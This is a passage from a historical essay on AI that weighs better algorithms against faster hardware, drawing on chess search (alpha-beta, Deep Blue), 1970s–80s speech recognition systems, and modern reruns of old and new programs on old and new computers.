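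His explanation fits the 1970s much better. Werbos had the method by 1974 and could have demonstrated it on almost any computer of the day. By his own account, he had already suggested to Minsky in the early 1970s that they write a paper together on training networks with several layers of smooth units. Minsky refused, saying that everybody knew a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos found no one else at MIT or Harvard who was interested. For the next ten years or so, the idea and computers able to test it were both available, but hardly anyone thought it worth spending an afternoon to test.

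## Expert knowledge against fast search in chess and speech

Werbos's method went untested for years partly because nobody had to compare it with anything. Chess programs, by contrast, competed in a yearly tournament from 1970, and in 1971 ARPA began paying several teams to build speech recognition systems that would meet the same targets by 1976. In both fields, some teams tried to give their programs an expert's knowledge, while others tried to make theirs examine more possibilities each second.

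### Searching the game tree

A chess program looks ahead by building a game tree, which starts from the current position and branches with each legal move and each possible reply. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35 moves per position. No program can follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, mostly by counting the pieces on each side. It then works backwards, taking the move with the best score at its own turns and assuming the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program.

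Looking ahead eight turns, four for each player, gives 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, final positions. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, the fastest PDP-10 of 1975 would have needed more than 600 years to choose one move.

Alpha-beta pruning, the idea missing from the chess master's program in McCarthy's example, removes most of this work. The program drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that shows the move is worse than one it has already examined. The name comes from two numbers that the program passes down the search tree. Alpha is the lowest score the program is already guaranteed, and beta is the highest score the opponent can already limit it to.

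The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always happens to try the best one first, the number of final positions it must score is

35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249.

To prove that its chosen move guarantees at least a certain score, the program must consider one of its own moves at each turn and every possible reply, a total of 35⁴ positions. To prove that no other move guarantees more, it must consider all of its own moves and one good reply to each, which adds another 35⁴. The two sets share one position, so the minimum is 2 × 35⁴ − 1. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the general formula for this minimum in 1975.

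Alpha-beta speeds up the search by a factor of about 750,000, cutting the PDP-10's time from six centuries to about seven and a half hours. DEC's machines were getting faster by some 20 percent a year, so the same gain from hardware would have taken 74 years. Unlike most rules of thumb, alpha-beta never changes the answer. It saves no work if the program always tries the worst move first, but programmers soon learned to guess a good order, for example by trying captures early. By the mid-1990s several programs searched trees within 50 percent of the smallest possible size.

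Pruning also made fast hardware more useful. Each extra turn multiplies the work by 35 without pruning, but only by about six, the square root of 35, when pruning is nearly perfect, so a machine six times as fast can then look one turn further ahead.

Turing and Shannon both wrote about chess programs but missed alpha-beta pruning, as McCarthy pointed out in a passage that Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* reproduces. This supports his view that very able people can overlook a simple idea. But once people had working programs, several quickly found this one. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a form of pruning in 1958, McCarthy's group at MIT had probably used the idea earlier, and the Russian mathematician Alexander Brudno published the first thorough treatment in 1963.

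### Choosing which moves to look at

Three million positions were still far too many for the computers of the 1960s, so most programs used selective search. They used rules based on chess knowledge to list a few plausible moves and ignored the rest. With seven moves on each list, eight turns of perfect pruning leave only 4,801 final positions, 625 times fewer than with 35 moves.

A shortlist can leave out the right move. If it includes that move 95 percent of the time, the chance of including it at all eight turns is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. Marsland called such methods unreliable and advised programmers to avoid them. The rules for choosing the shortlist were supposed to contain a chess player's judgement about which moves are worth considering, the same skill Dreyfus had said nobody could program.

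The strongest chess program of the early 1970s came from Northwestern University, where the students Larry Atkin, Keith Gorlen and David Slate began writing it in their spare time. It searched only a shortlist of moves and won the first three American tournaments. But in an account quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin expected it to collapse soon in a series of humiliating blunders, and complained that it was hard even to find the code that judged positions. In 1973 they started again and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new program, Chess 4.0, won that year's tournament a few months later with little testing. It came second in 1974, according to *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988), and its successors won four more American titles and the 1977 world championship.

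These victories are weaker evidence for full-width search than they seem. The program Chess ran on Control Data supercomputers, which most of its rivals didn't have, and its predecessor, which searched selectively, had also won on them. The rewrite also produced cleaner code that Slate and Atkin could understand and improve.

James Gillogly's Tech, written at Carnegie Mellon in 1970, is better evidence for fast search. Tech searched every move and scored the final positions by counting pieces, using a little positional analysis to break ties. Gillogly offered it as a benchmark, since such a simple program would improve whenever computers did. It came second in 1971 and 1972. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the basic idea was largely Allen Newell's, although Newell and Simon had based their 1957 forecast of a computer champion on clever rules of thumb.

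Others followed as they got faster machines. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, discarding some moves to save time. *Computer Chess and Search* reports that the time saved was often not worth the risk, and a faster Cray computer let the programmers stop discarding moves. Selective search had made sense only while machines were slow.

### What a deeper search was worth

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when he beat Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½, though he lost a game. According to *Chess and Informatics*, a program first earned a master's rating in 1981, and Belle reached that level soon afterwards.

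Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built the chess machine Belle with special circuits for generating moves. By 1980 it examined about 160,000 positions a second. Thompson measured how much deeper search improved its play by matching it against copies of itself that looked one turn further ahead. The copy that looked three turns ahead scored only 4 points out of 20 against the copy that looked four turns ahead.

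A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent. In Thompson's 1982 experiment, each extra turn a program looked ahead raised its rating by an average of 246 points, and in a larger experiment the next year the gain was 217. Each extra turn takes about six times the work, so doubling a machine's speed added roughly 85 to 95 points. Thompson later recalled working out in the early 1980s that a program that looked 12 or 13 turns ahead could compete for the world title.

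Thompson's measurements came from very few games. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) shows that matches of 20 games are too short to measure a difference in strength with any confidence. If one player wins 16 of 20 points, its true advantage could be anywhere from about 90 rating points to more than 600. Heinz thought a match needed at least 1,000 games, and played more than 17,000 with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. The version that searched deeper kept winning at every depth from 5 to 12 turns, but its margin shrank as both versions searched further. So Thompson was right that depth is valuable, but the rate of improvement he measured could not continue indefinitely.

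### Fifty thousand patterns or twenty million positions

Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, led the Carnegie Mellon team that built the chess computer Hitech in the mid-1980s. Reddy used it in his 1988 address to show how knowledge and search can replace one another. A human master knows about 50,000 patterns and usually considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving. Hitech had fewer than 200 rules, but made up for this by examining about 20 million positions, at least 200,000 times as many as a master.

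The first of these ratios is rough because it compares patterns with rules. A rule such as "a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop is valuable" applies to a huge number of positions, while a master's pattern may be one particular arrangement around a castled king. But the ratios do explain how a program could play master-level chess when nobody had written down most of what a master knows. The program made up for the missing knowledge by examining many more positions, which was practical only because a chess position takes so little work to examine.

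Knowledge still helped when programs searched at similar speeds. Hitech searched at about the same rate as Belle and played noticeably better, probably because its chips could recognise more features of a position without slowing down. Berliner's team also tested a version with less chess knowledge, called Lotech. It gained 232 points from each extra turn of search, while Hitech gained 195, which suggests that deeper search gradually makes up for missing knowledge. These matches had only 16 games each, though, so Heinz's objection applies to them too.

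### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a project by students at Carnegie Mellon, several of whom IBM hired in 1989 and 1990. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. The version of Deep Blue that lost to Kasparov in 1996 examined 50 to 100 million a second. The 1997 version had 480 special chips and averaged 126 million a second over the match, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). At three minutes a move, it searched every possibility to an average depth of 12.2 turns, almost exactly the depth Thompson had expected a contender to reach.

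The table shows how many full turns Deep Blue and an IBM 704 examining about 2.5 positions a second could each search in three minutes. Deep Blue's 12 is a measured average. The other figures are calculations that assume 35 possible moves a turn and, where they use pruning, that moves are examined in the best possible order.

| | IBM 704 (1954) | Deep Blue (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Without alpha-beta | 1 | 6 |
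| With alpha-beta | 2 | 12 |

Alpha-beta lets the 704 search one turn further ahead and lets Deep Blue search six turns further. With its speed alone, Deep Blue would have searched six turns ahead, about as far as programs of the late 1970s. So it makes little sense to divide credit for the victory between alpha-beta and the hardware, because each made the other more valuable.

Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open column, where it is strong because no pawns are in the way. The designers gave a rook about half the credit for an open column when the pawn in front of it could move aside by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say this refinement was critically important in the second game, which Deep Blue won. The machine also had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to guide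 its openings. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, calls speed secondary in the design of the chip.

After losing in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year improving how the machine judged positions. They left the parallel search largely alone, although they estimated that it used only about a tenth of the chips' capacity. They also checked some of the values that experts had set by hand. A program that learned from grandmasters' moves showed that those experts had consistently undervalued the pawns sheltering a king, and the team raised those values before the rematch.

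Deep Blue's score rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3½, which corresponds to a gain of about 180 rating points. At Thompson's rate, the extra speed was worth between 30 and 125 points, and probably less at such a depth. The new chess knowledge could explain the rest of the gain, but two matches of six games are too few to tell. Campbell and colleagues say the large search, the selective extension of forcing lines and the complex judgement of positions were all critical to the victory.

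Chess also suited this approach unusually well. It is usually contrasted with Go, a board game in which a player has about 250 moves to choose from. Searching eight turns ahead in Go with perfect pruning means examining 7.8 billion positions, which would take about a minute at Deep Blue's speed. But nobody knew how to score the positions at the end. In chess, counting pieces is crude but worked well enough for Tech to finish second in a national tournament. Go has no equivalent, and programs became stronger than the best players only in 2016, after they had learned from games how to judge positions.

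### A thousand words in five years

Speech was a harder problem than chess because a computer had to interpret the sound before it had anything like a chess position to search from. People run words together, pronounce them differently each time and leave sounds out. The word a listener hears also depends on the words around it. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give an example in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, where a program that can't tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has to choose among four versions of one short phrase.

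In 1971 a study group led by Newell set ARPA's targets for speech understanding. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, in a quiet room and on one narrow subject. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. The teams had five years to meet these targets, and almost nobody had experience with connected speech.

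Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built several speech systems to learn from and then throw away. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and got 69 percent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. James Baker's Dragon, demonstrated in 1974, put all of this knowledge into one large network in which each path was a possible sentence, and searched every path at once for the best match. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong and was five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

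In his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre then compared the two systems to find out which of their design choices mattered. His own system, Harpy, kept Dragon's network but dropped its probabilities and most of its searching. To build the network, a program first turned the grammar into a map of which words could follow which. It then replaced each word with a diagram of its possible pronunciations and adjusted the joins between words. The network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to build on a 1975 PDP-10.

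Harpy worked through the sounds of a sentence from left to right. At each sound it extended every remaining path, scored how well each one matched, and dropped any whose score was too far below the best. Its designers called this beam search. Harpy kept few paths and ran quickly when one was clearly ahead, but kept all those that scored close to the best. It typically checked only about 3 percent of the network. Unlike alpha-beta, beam search can discard the right answer, but it delays choosing between close paths until it has processed more of the sentence.

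### Harpy against Hearsay-II

The other system at Carnegie Mellon, Hearsay-II, was closer to what most AI researchers then thought intelligence required. Independent modules, each with its own kind of expertise, wrote guesses about sounds, syllables, words and phrases on a shared "blackboard". Each module could respond to any other's guesses, and a scheduler decided which to run next. Two outside contractors also built systems. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built another.

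| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers tested | many | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sentences tested | – | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Words possible at each point, on average | – | 33 | 33 or 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% | 9% or 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | about 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets, and it used about a tenth of the computing allowed. On the 1975 PDP-10, it would still have taken about 16 seconds to process one second of speech.

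HWIM and SDC had much harder tasks, because their grammars allowed several times as many words at each point, so their scores are little evidence about their methods. Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a task, but Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and one fewer would have matched Harpy's result. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Hearsay-II misunderstood 16 percent of the sentences in a longer test of about 100, with the same simple grammar. Harpy was therefore probably more accurate than Hearsay-II, and it was certainly faster.

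Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, Hearsay-II, gave three likely reasons for Harpy's accuracy. Harpy was fast enough to keep paths that looked bad at first. It had better rules for how the pronunciation of words changes when they run together, which Hearsay-II could have copied. And its quick test runs had let Lowerre tune it far more. The first and third reasons depend on speed, and the third is Moravec's argument that faster machines allow more experiments, except that here the speed came from a better program.

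Harpy was also full of hand-written knowledge, including the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for joining words. Its designers had put that knowledge into a network that a simple program could search quickly. Building the network took 13 hours, or about 84 billion instructions. Harpy then used so many fewer instructions than Hearsay-II that it made up for this after about 25 minutes of speech. However, a freer grammar would make the network enormously larger, and Erman and colleagues expected trouble fitting more complex kinds of knowledge into it.

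Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He attributed the field's slow progress to the number of design decisions. A designer had 10 to 15 choices to make, each with 3 to 10 options, so there were between a million and a hundred million possible systems, and nobody could judge one choice without building the rest of the system. On this account, engineering could be the bottleneck even when most of the ideas already existed.

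### Counting words

IBM's speech group went further than Harpy by having its system learn most of its knowledge from recordings and text. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who joined IBM in 1972, led the group, and Lalit Bahl and Robert Mercer worked with him. They treated recognition as a problem of probability. Of all the possible sentences, the program should choose the one for which this product is largest:

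(probability that someone says the sentence) × (probability that the sentence produces these sounds)

Suppose the sounds fit "till Bob rings" three times as well as "tell Bob rings", but "tell Bob" is a hundred times as common as "till Bob" in a large collection of text. Multiplying fit by frequency favours "tell" by a factor of about 33, without anyone having to write a rule about which verbs take a person as their object.

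The group estimated the probability of the sounds with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden steps, each likely to produce certain sounds. Baker had used this kind of model in Dragon. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the probabilities so that the model better fits a set of recorded sentences. To judge whole sentences, the group counted how often each sequence of three words occurred in text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion such sequences, most of which never appear in any collection of text, so the group also had to invent ways of estimating the probability of unseen sequences.

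Jelinek liked to joke that the system got better whenever a linguist left the group. In 1985 Mercer summed up their experience as "There is no data like more data", according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. By around that time an IBM system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but each user had to train it first and pause between words.

### Sphinx

Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student of Reddy's, brought the statistical approach back to Carnegie Mellon and combined it with knowledge about speech. Lee has recalled that Reddy disagreed with the approach but paid for the work anyway. Lee trained the resulting system, Sphinx, on some 4,200 sentences from 105 people. It recognised continuous speech with a 997-word vocabulary from people whose voices were not in the training data, whereas Harpy had needed about 20 sentences from each new speaker.

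Lee's group measured how much Sphinx's performance depended on knowledge of grammar. With statistics on how often one word follows another, Sphinx got about 4 percent of words wrong. With only a list of allowed word pairs, the error rate was 6 percent. With no grammar, so that any of the 997 words could come next, it was 29 percent. Removing the grammar therefore increased errors about sevenfold, even in a system built on learning and search. The test slightly overstated the benefit of grammar, because the statistics came from the same patterns that the organisers had used to write the test sentences.

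Sphinx's models of sounds also depended on what people knew about speech. The "t" in "two" differs from the "t" in "stop" because of the neighbouring sounds, so Lee gave Sphinx separate models for the same sound in different surroundings. Many of these thousands of combinations had too few recordings, so he had a program use the data to merge the ones that sounded alike.

Making Sphinx fast took a lot of ordinary work. In his address, Reddy described six improvements that together made it about 75 times as fast, an average of slightly more than a factor of two each. None of them would count as a stroke of genius. Waiting for computers to provide the same speedup, which is more than six doublings, would have taken around a decade.

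Reddy ended that address with challenges for the next thirty years, including a world-champion chess machine and a telephone that translates speech. In 2021, Mani counted the first as completed in 1997 and the second as mostly done.

### Where the knowledge came from

In both fields, the winning programs relied on knowledge, but less of it took the form of rules for what to do next. Deep Blue used its 8,000 features only to score positions and chose its moves by search. Sphinx got most of its knowledge from recordings. The programs that struggled had to rely on a specialist's advice for early decisions, such as which seven moves to consider, and could not easily recover when the advice was wrong. This counts against Feigenbaum's view of how to build expert programs more than against his claim that knowledge matters.

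The history of chess and speech programs also only partly supports the argument for computing power. Alpha-beta, beam search and the training of hidden Markov models were new ideas, and a program without them would have gained little from the machines of the 1980s. But there were few such ideas, and each could be explained in a page. Most of the time between idea and result went into engineering. Hsu's team, for example, spent more than three years on Deep Blue's chip. McCarthy's estimate that artificial intelligence would need 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of a Manhattan Project fairly describes this mixture of ideas and engineering.

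Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning from rewards, later drew a general lesson from these and other fields in favour of methods that use growing computing power. But chess and speech were favourable cases because their programs were easy to score. Programmers could check whether a chess program had won, or compare a speech program's output with what the speaker had said, so they could test a change overnight and keep it if the score improved. McCarthy's trip-planning program had no such score, and no amount of searching would help until somebody found a way to tell a good plan from a bad one.

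## New programs on old computers, old programs on new ones

Running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones can separate the value of a better program from that of a faster computer, which neither the chess tournaments nor ARPA's speech project could do. Before anyone tried this, people who wanted to divide the credit had to work from historical records.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of progress in chess, Go, factoring large numbers and several other problems where progress is easy to measure. She usually estimated how much improvement faster computers would have produced by themselves and credited the rest to better algorithms. She concluded that algorithms had contributed from half as much as hardware to just as much, or a third to a half of the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades,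 and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that.

Chess records show how unreliable it is to subtract hardware's contribution from total progress and credit the rest to programming. David Levy, who won the 1978 bet against McCarthy, and his co-author Monty Newborn gave figures that attributed all the improvement between 1978 and 1989 to hardware and none to programming, which Grace found implausible. In 2008 the main Swedish rating list moved to a faster computer just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, so ratings jumped for two reasons. Grace also warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) complained that earlier estimates relied on little data or narrow problems, and gathered their own data from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

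Grace suggested running historical algorithms on modern hardware. In 2020 Johannes Fichte and colleagues did this for one of the domains she had studied, programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. New programs on computers from around 2000 did slightly better than programs from around 2000 on new computers.

### A champion on a 1994 desktop

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how old a computer could be and still play chess like a world champion, given a modern program. He used Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016 that was among the strongest. He simulated older computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, since a program allowed a thousandth of its usual number plays about as it would on a machine a thousandth as fast. He ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and older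 programs, then used published benchmarks to match each limit to a computer.

On a 2019 desktop running at about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish was rated about 3,400. At 68 MIPS it was still rated 2,850, the same as Kasparov. The 100 MHz Intel 486, released in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had written the program. By Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue had about 44,000 times as much computing power.

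Hippke gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, though he thought this made little difference. Old chips also examined fewer positions for each MIPS. A 150 MHz Pentium managed about 20 a second per MIPS and a recent chip about 47, which sets the old machine back by a factor of two, or about eighteen months of hardware progress. Another error probably goes the other way, because tests in which a program plays copies of itself exaggerate differences in strength. Slowing Stockfish down may therefore have weakened it less than the tests suggest.

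Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked for the reverse experiment, an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all of the first 1,000 games, which showed that the gap was large but not how large. In a longer match of 1,911 games, Rebel got 18 draws and no wins, which put its rating at 2,689, about 940 points below Stockfish's. Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 2,415, so a computer about 200 times as fast had added only 274 points.

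| | Computer of about 1994 | Computer of about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,850 | about 3,400 |

These ratings come from different lists and from games of different lengths, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, the new program on the old computer has a higher rating than the old program on the new one. The newer program also gained more from the faster computer, roughly 50 points for each doubling of speed, compared with 36 for Rebel.

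### What the percentages depend on

The total gap between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a 2020 computer was 1,215 points. Hippke attributed 274 of them, or 23 percent, to hardware and the rest to programming. But he warned against quoting a fixed percentage because, as Heinz had found, extra searching brings diminishing returns. The program Houdini 3 gained 303 points when it went from 2,000 positions a move to 4,000, but only 79 from 2 million to 4 million. Hardware's share therefore shrinks over longer periods, and Hippke put it at about half over ten years and 22 percent over twenty-five.

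Hardware's share rises to 44 percent when progress is measured in speed instead of rating points. Rebel needed about 800 times as many positions per move to match Stockfish 13, while the hardware had become 200 times as fast. That is 9.6 doublings from better programming and 7.6 from better computers.

The answer also depends on the level of play one wants to reach. Christiano calculated from Hippke's data that a team with a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks much more important on this measure. But no practical amount of hardware would bring a 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so reaching that standard required better programming.

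### Why a modern program flatters an old computer

Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) distinguishes better software from software that merely suits bigger computers. A program improved for years on fast machines may contain ideas that would have been useless on slow ones, and an old program may run badly on a fast machine because nobody designed it for one. Christiano therefore wanted to test the new program on the old machine and the old program on the new machine. The first experiment measures improvement at the old task, and the second measures that improvement together with the adaptation.

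He also pointed out that some of a modern program's knowledge comes from large computers. The clearest case is a table of endgames, in which a computer has worked out the right result for every position with only a few pieces left. The largest tables take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 points to a program's rating. Hippke left them out, but he couldn't remove what programmers had learned by testing.

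A program that a small change has made 5 points stronger scores 50.7 percent against its old self. If half the games are draws, the programmer needs about 10,000 games to be reasonably sure that the gain isn't luck. At three minutes a move, a game with 40 moves on each side takes four hours, so one 486 would have needed more than four and a half years to test the change. At the speeds in Hippke's experiment, the 2019 computer does the same searching in about 27 hours. A programmer in 1994 could have used faster games, at the risk of choosing changes that help only in fast games. Stockfish's developers ran many such tests, so the 486 in Hippke's experiment benefits from an enormous amount of computing that nobody could have done in 1994.

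The effect is even stronger for programs that learn. Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself, reached a rating of about 3,000 when Hippke slowed it to the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium. That is well above Kasparov's rating, but nobody could have trained the network on Pentiums in a reasonable time.

Chess programmers disagree about how to separate software progress from hardware progress. In *The future of computer chess*, an online discussion, one side argued that real software progress ought to fit into the 64 kilobytes of a 1980s chess computer, and that anything that didn't fit might be hardware progress. The other side replied that, by the same logic, there had been no progress since Turing's day. They cited a recent version of Stockfish without a neural network, which crushed a strong program from 2005 with a thousandth of its opponent's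 thinking time. That margin is too large to be an accident of tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement people could have found on slower machines.

### The digit reader of 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one of the first neural networks trained with backpropagation to do a practical job. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the US Postal Service supplied 9,298 scanned examples from mail sorted in Buffalo, the city where Rosenblatt had built the Mark I. The group trained the network on 7,291 of them and tested it on the other 2,007.

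Each image was 16 by 16 pixels. The network applied the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so it could detect a stroke anywhere in it and needed fewer than 10,000 weights. Rosenblatt's machine could not do this. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun (1989) noted that people had chosen the weights for the first few layers of the group's previous system by hand, whereas backpropagation now set all of them.

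In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt and retrained the network. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, down from three days on a Sun workstation. The original digits seem to be lost, so he took digits from a later collection and shrank them to the same size. His copy misread 4.1 percent of the test digits, compared with 5 percent in 1989.

He then made the changes that a researcher of 2022 would make, without enlarging the network. He replaced the measure of error and the method of adjusting the weights. He moved training images by a pixel in random directions to give the network more variety. Finally, he changed the type of unit and switched off a random quarter of the inputs to one layer during training, which discourages a network from memorising its examples. The last column of the table shows the original three days scaled up by the number of examples each version had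 to process.

| Version | Errors in 2,007 test digits | Training time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 3 days |
| New error measure and weight adjustment | 72 | 3 days |
| The same, with shifted images | 43 | 8 days |
| The same, with random switching-off and new units | 32 | 10 days |
| Copy of the 1989 network, trained on 50,000 digits | 54 | 3 months |

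Ideas developed over 33 years removed about 60 percent of the errors. Using seven times as many training digits, with no new ideas, removed about a third of the errors but took thirty times as much computation. Combining the new ideas with the extra digits left 24 errors. Karpathy thought further gains would need a larger network, and so a more powerful computer.

He already knew which changes were likely to work. Even so, the four successful versions in the middle and top of the table would have taken about 24 days to run on the 1989 workstation. He also tried versions that failed, including a small transformer for images that could not match the older design at this size. Many of the best-known inventions since 1989 help only in much larger networks, so they would have been of little use to LeCun's group.

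### Modern networks on vintage machines

Hobbyists have gone further and run recent kinds of network on old computers. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes one who trained a transformer, a design from 2017, on a PDP-11, DEC's smaller and cheaper line of 1970s computers. The transformer has 1,216 weights, fits in 32 kilobytes and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. *ATTN/11*, by the programmer, known online as dbrll, gives a training time of five and a half minutes on a real PDP-11/34A. The same program took about three and a half minutes on a PDP-11 model from 1979, according to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*.

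The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken an estimated six and a half hours. Choosing a separate learning speed for each part of the network cut this to two and a half hours. Most of the remaining speedup came from rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, with whole-number arithmetic and tables in place of slow calculations. Engineering made the program about 70 times as fast without changing the underlying idea. But dbrll first checked the arithmetic in a modern programming system, and had help from AI tools.

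An ordinary program can reverse eight digits in a few lines, but the demonstration matters because the network learned the rule from examples, and all its layers were adjustable. Dbrll had previously written a program that learns exclusive-or by backpropagation for the IBM 1130 of 1965 and an early PDP-11 of 1970. Together, these programs leave little doubt that a small demonstration of multilayer learning was possible when Werbos was looking for someone interested in his method.

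Networks that produce text need more computing power. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a second-hand Pentium II computer, bought for £118.88, running networks that others had trained on modern machines. Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives the processor's speed as 350 MHz. A network with 260,000 weights wrote simple stories at 39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. A network with 15 million weights produced about one token a second. EXO Labs estimated 0.0093 tokens a second for a model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a hundred-word answer would take about four hours.

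The new design seems to stop helping on an even smaller machine. Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* quotes the makers of a transformer for a 1 MHz home computer of the 1980s. It takes about a minute to produce each token, and they concede that its sentences are broken. In the discussion *Soul Player C64*, posted by adunk, one commenter was pretty sure that counting which words follow which, as IBM's speech group did, would predict text better at that size. Nobody in the discussion ran the comparison, but the suspicion fits Karpathy's failed transformer. Leela also lost more than Stockfish did as the computer got slower. Some ideas are useful only once computers are fast enough, so someone who had thought of the transformer in 1975 might reasonably have dropped it after a few tests.

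### Training the digit reader in 1970

The 1989 digit reader is a more useful test case than a toy program because it did a job people wanted done. The time it would have taken to train on a 1970 computer depends on four quantities.

1. Reading one digit takes about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition.
2. Backpropagation has to work out the slopes for both the units and the weights, which roughly triples the work, to 192,000.
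3. Training showed the network 7,291 digits 23 times, or 167,693 in all. That makes about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications with their additions.
4. A computer of the period also had to fetch each number, keep track of its place and store the result, and its multiplications were slow. Allowing the equivalent of 10 average instructions for each step gives 3.2 × 10¹¹ instructions.

At 1 MIPS this takes 322,000 seconds, or just under four days.

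The fourth figure is a guess, but it can be checked against the 1989 run. The Sun workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, so three days of training took about 2.6 × 10¹² instructions, eight times the estimate. LeCun's group used general-purpose research software and a more elaborate way of adjusting the weights, both of which slowed the training. With equally slow software, a 1-MIPS machine would have needed a month. The PDP-10 that AI laboratories actually had in 1970 ran at 0.38 MIPS, so it would have needed ten days by the original estimate and eleven weeks with the slower software.

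These estimates assume that nobody else was using the computer. A complete PDP-10 system cost $1.2 million, so over a working life of five years a month of its time was worth about $20,000, a small part of the million dollars a year that ARPA was giving MIT's AI group. Memory would not have been an obstacle. The weights fit into about 10,000 words, and the program could have read the images from disk one by one, since each digit needs about two seconds of arithmetic even on the faster estimate.

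The doubtful assumption is that the digits would have been available. Nobody in 1970 had thousands of labelled, scanned digits to hand out. If preparing one image by the photographic methods of the early 1960s took ten minutes, preparing 9,298 would have taken one person about nine months. Better scanners existed by 1970, so this may be an overestimate, but somebody would still have had to collect the mail, label every digit and believe that the result would justify the trouble. The calculation also assumes that the researcher of 1970 already had a finished design, including the number of layers, the shared weights and suitable starting values.

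### Finding the idea

McCarthy had asked Moravec for a slow demonstration on the computer they already had. The reruns include several such demonstrations, and they refute the claim that 1970s machines were too weak to train any useful multilayer network. But those machines were far from able to train ResNet-152, so whether they were powerful enough depends heavily on the task.

But a rerun measures only the computing a finished idea needs, not the computing used in the attempts that led to it. Suppose a good design for the digit reader takes 100 training runs to find. With software as slow as LeCun's, those runs would take about ten months on his workstation and more than eight years at 1 MIPS. On Karpathy's laptop they would take two and a half hours. Researchers can save some of this time by experimenting on smaller networks, but the results can be misleading, as the transformer shows.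 LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

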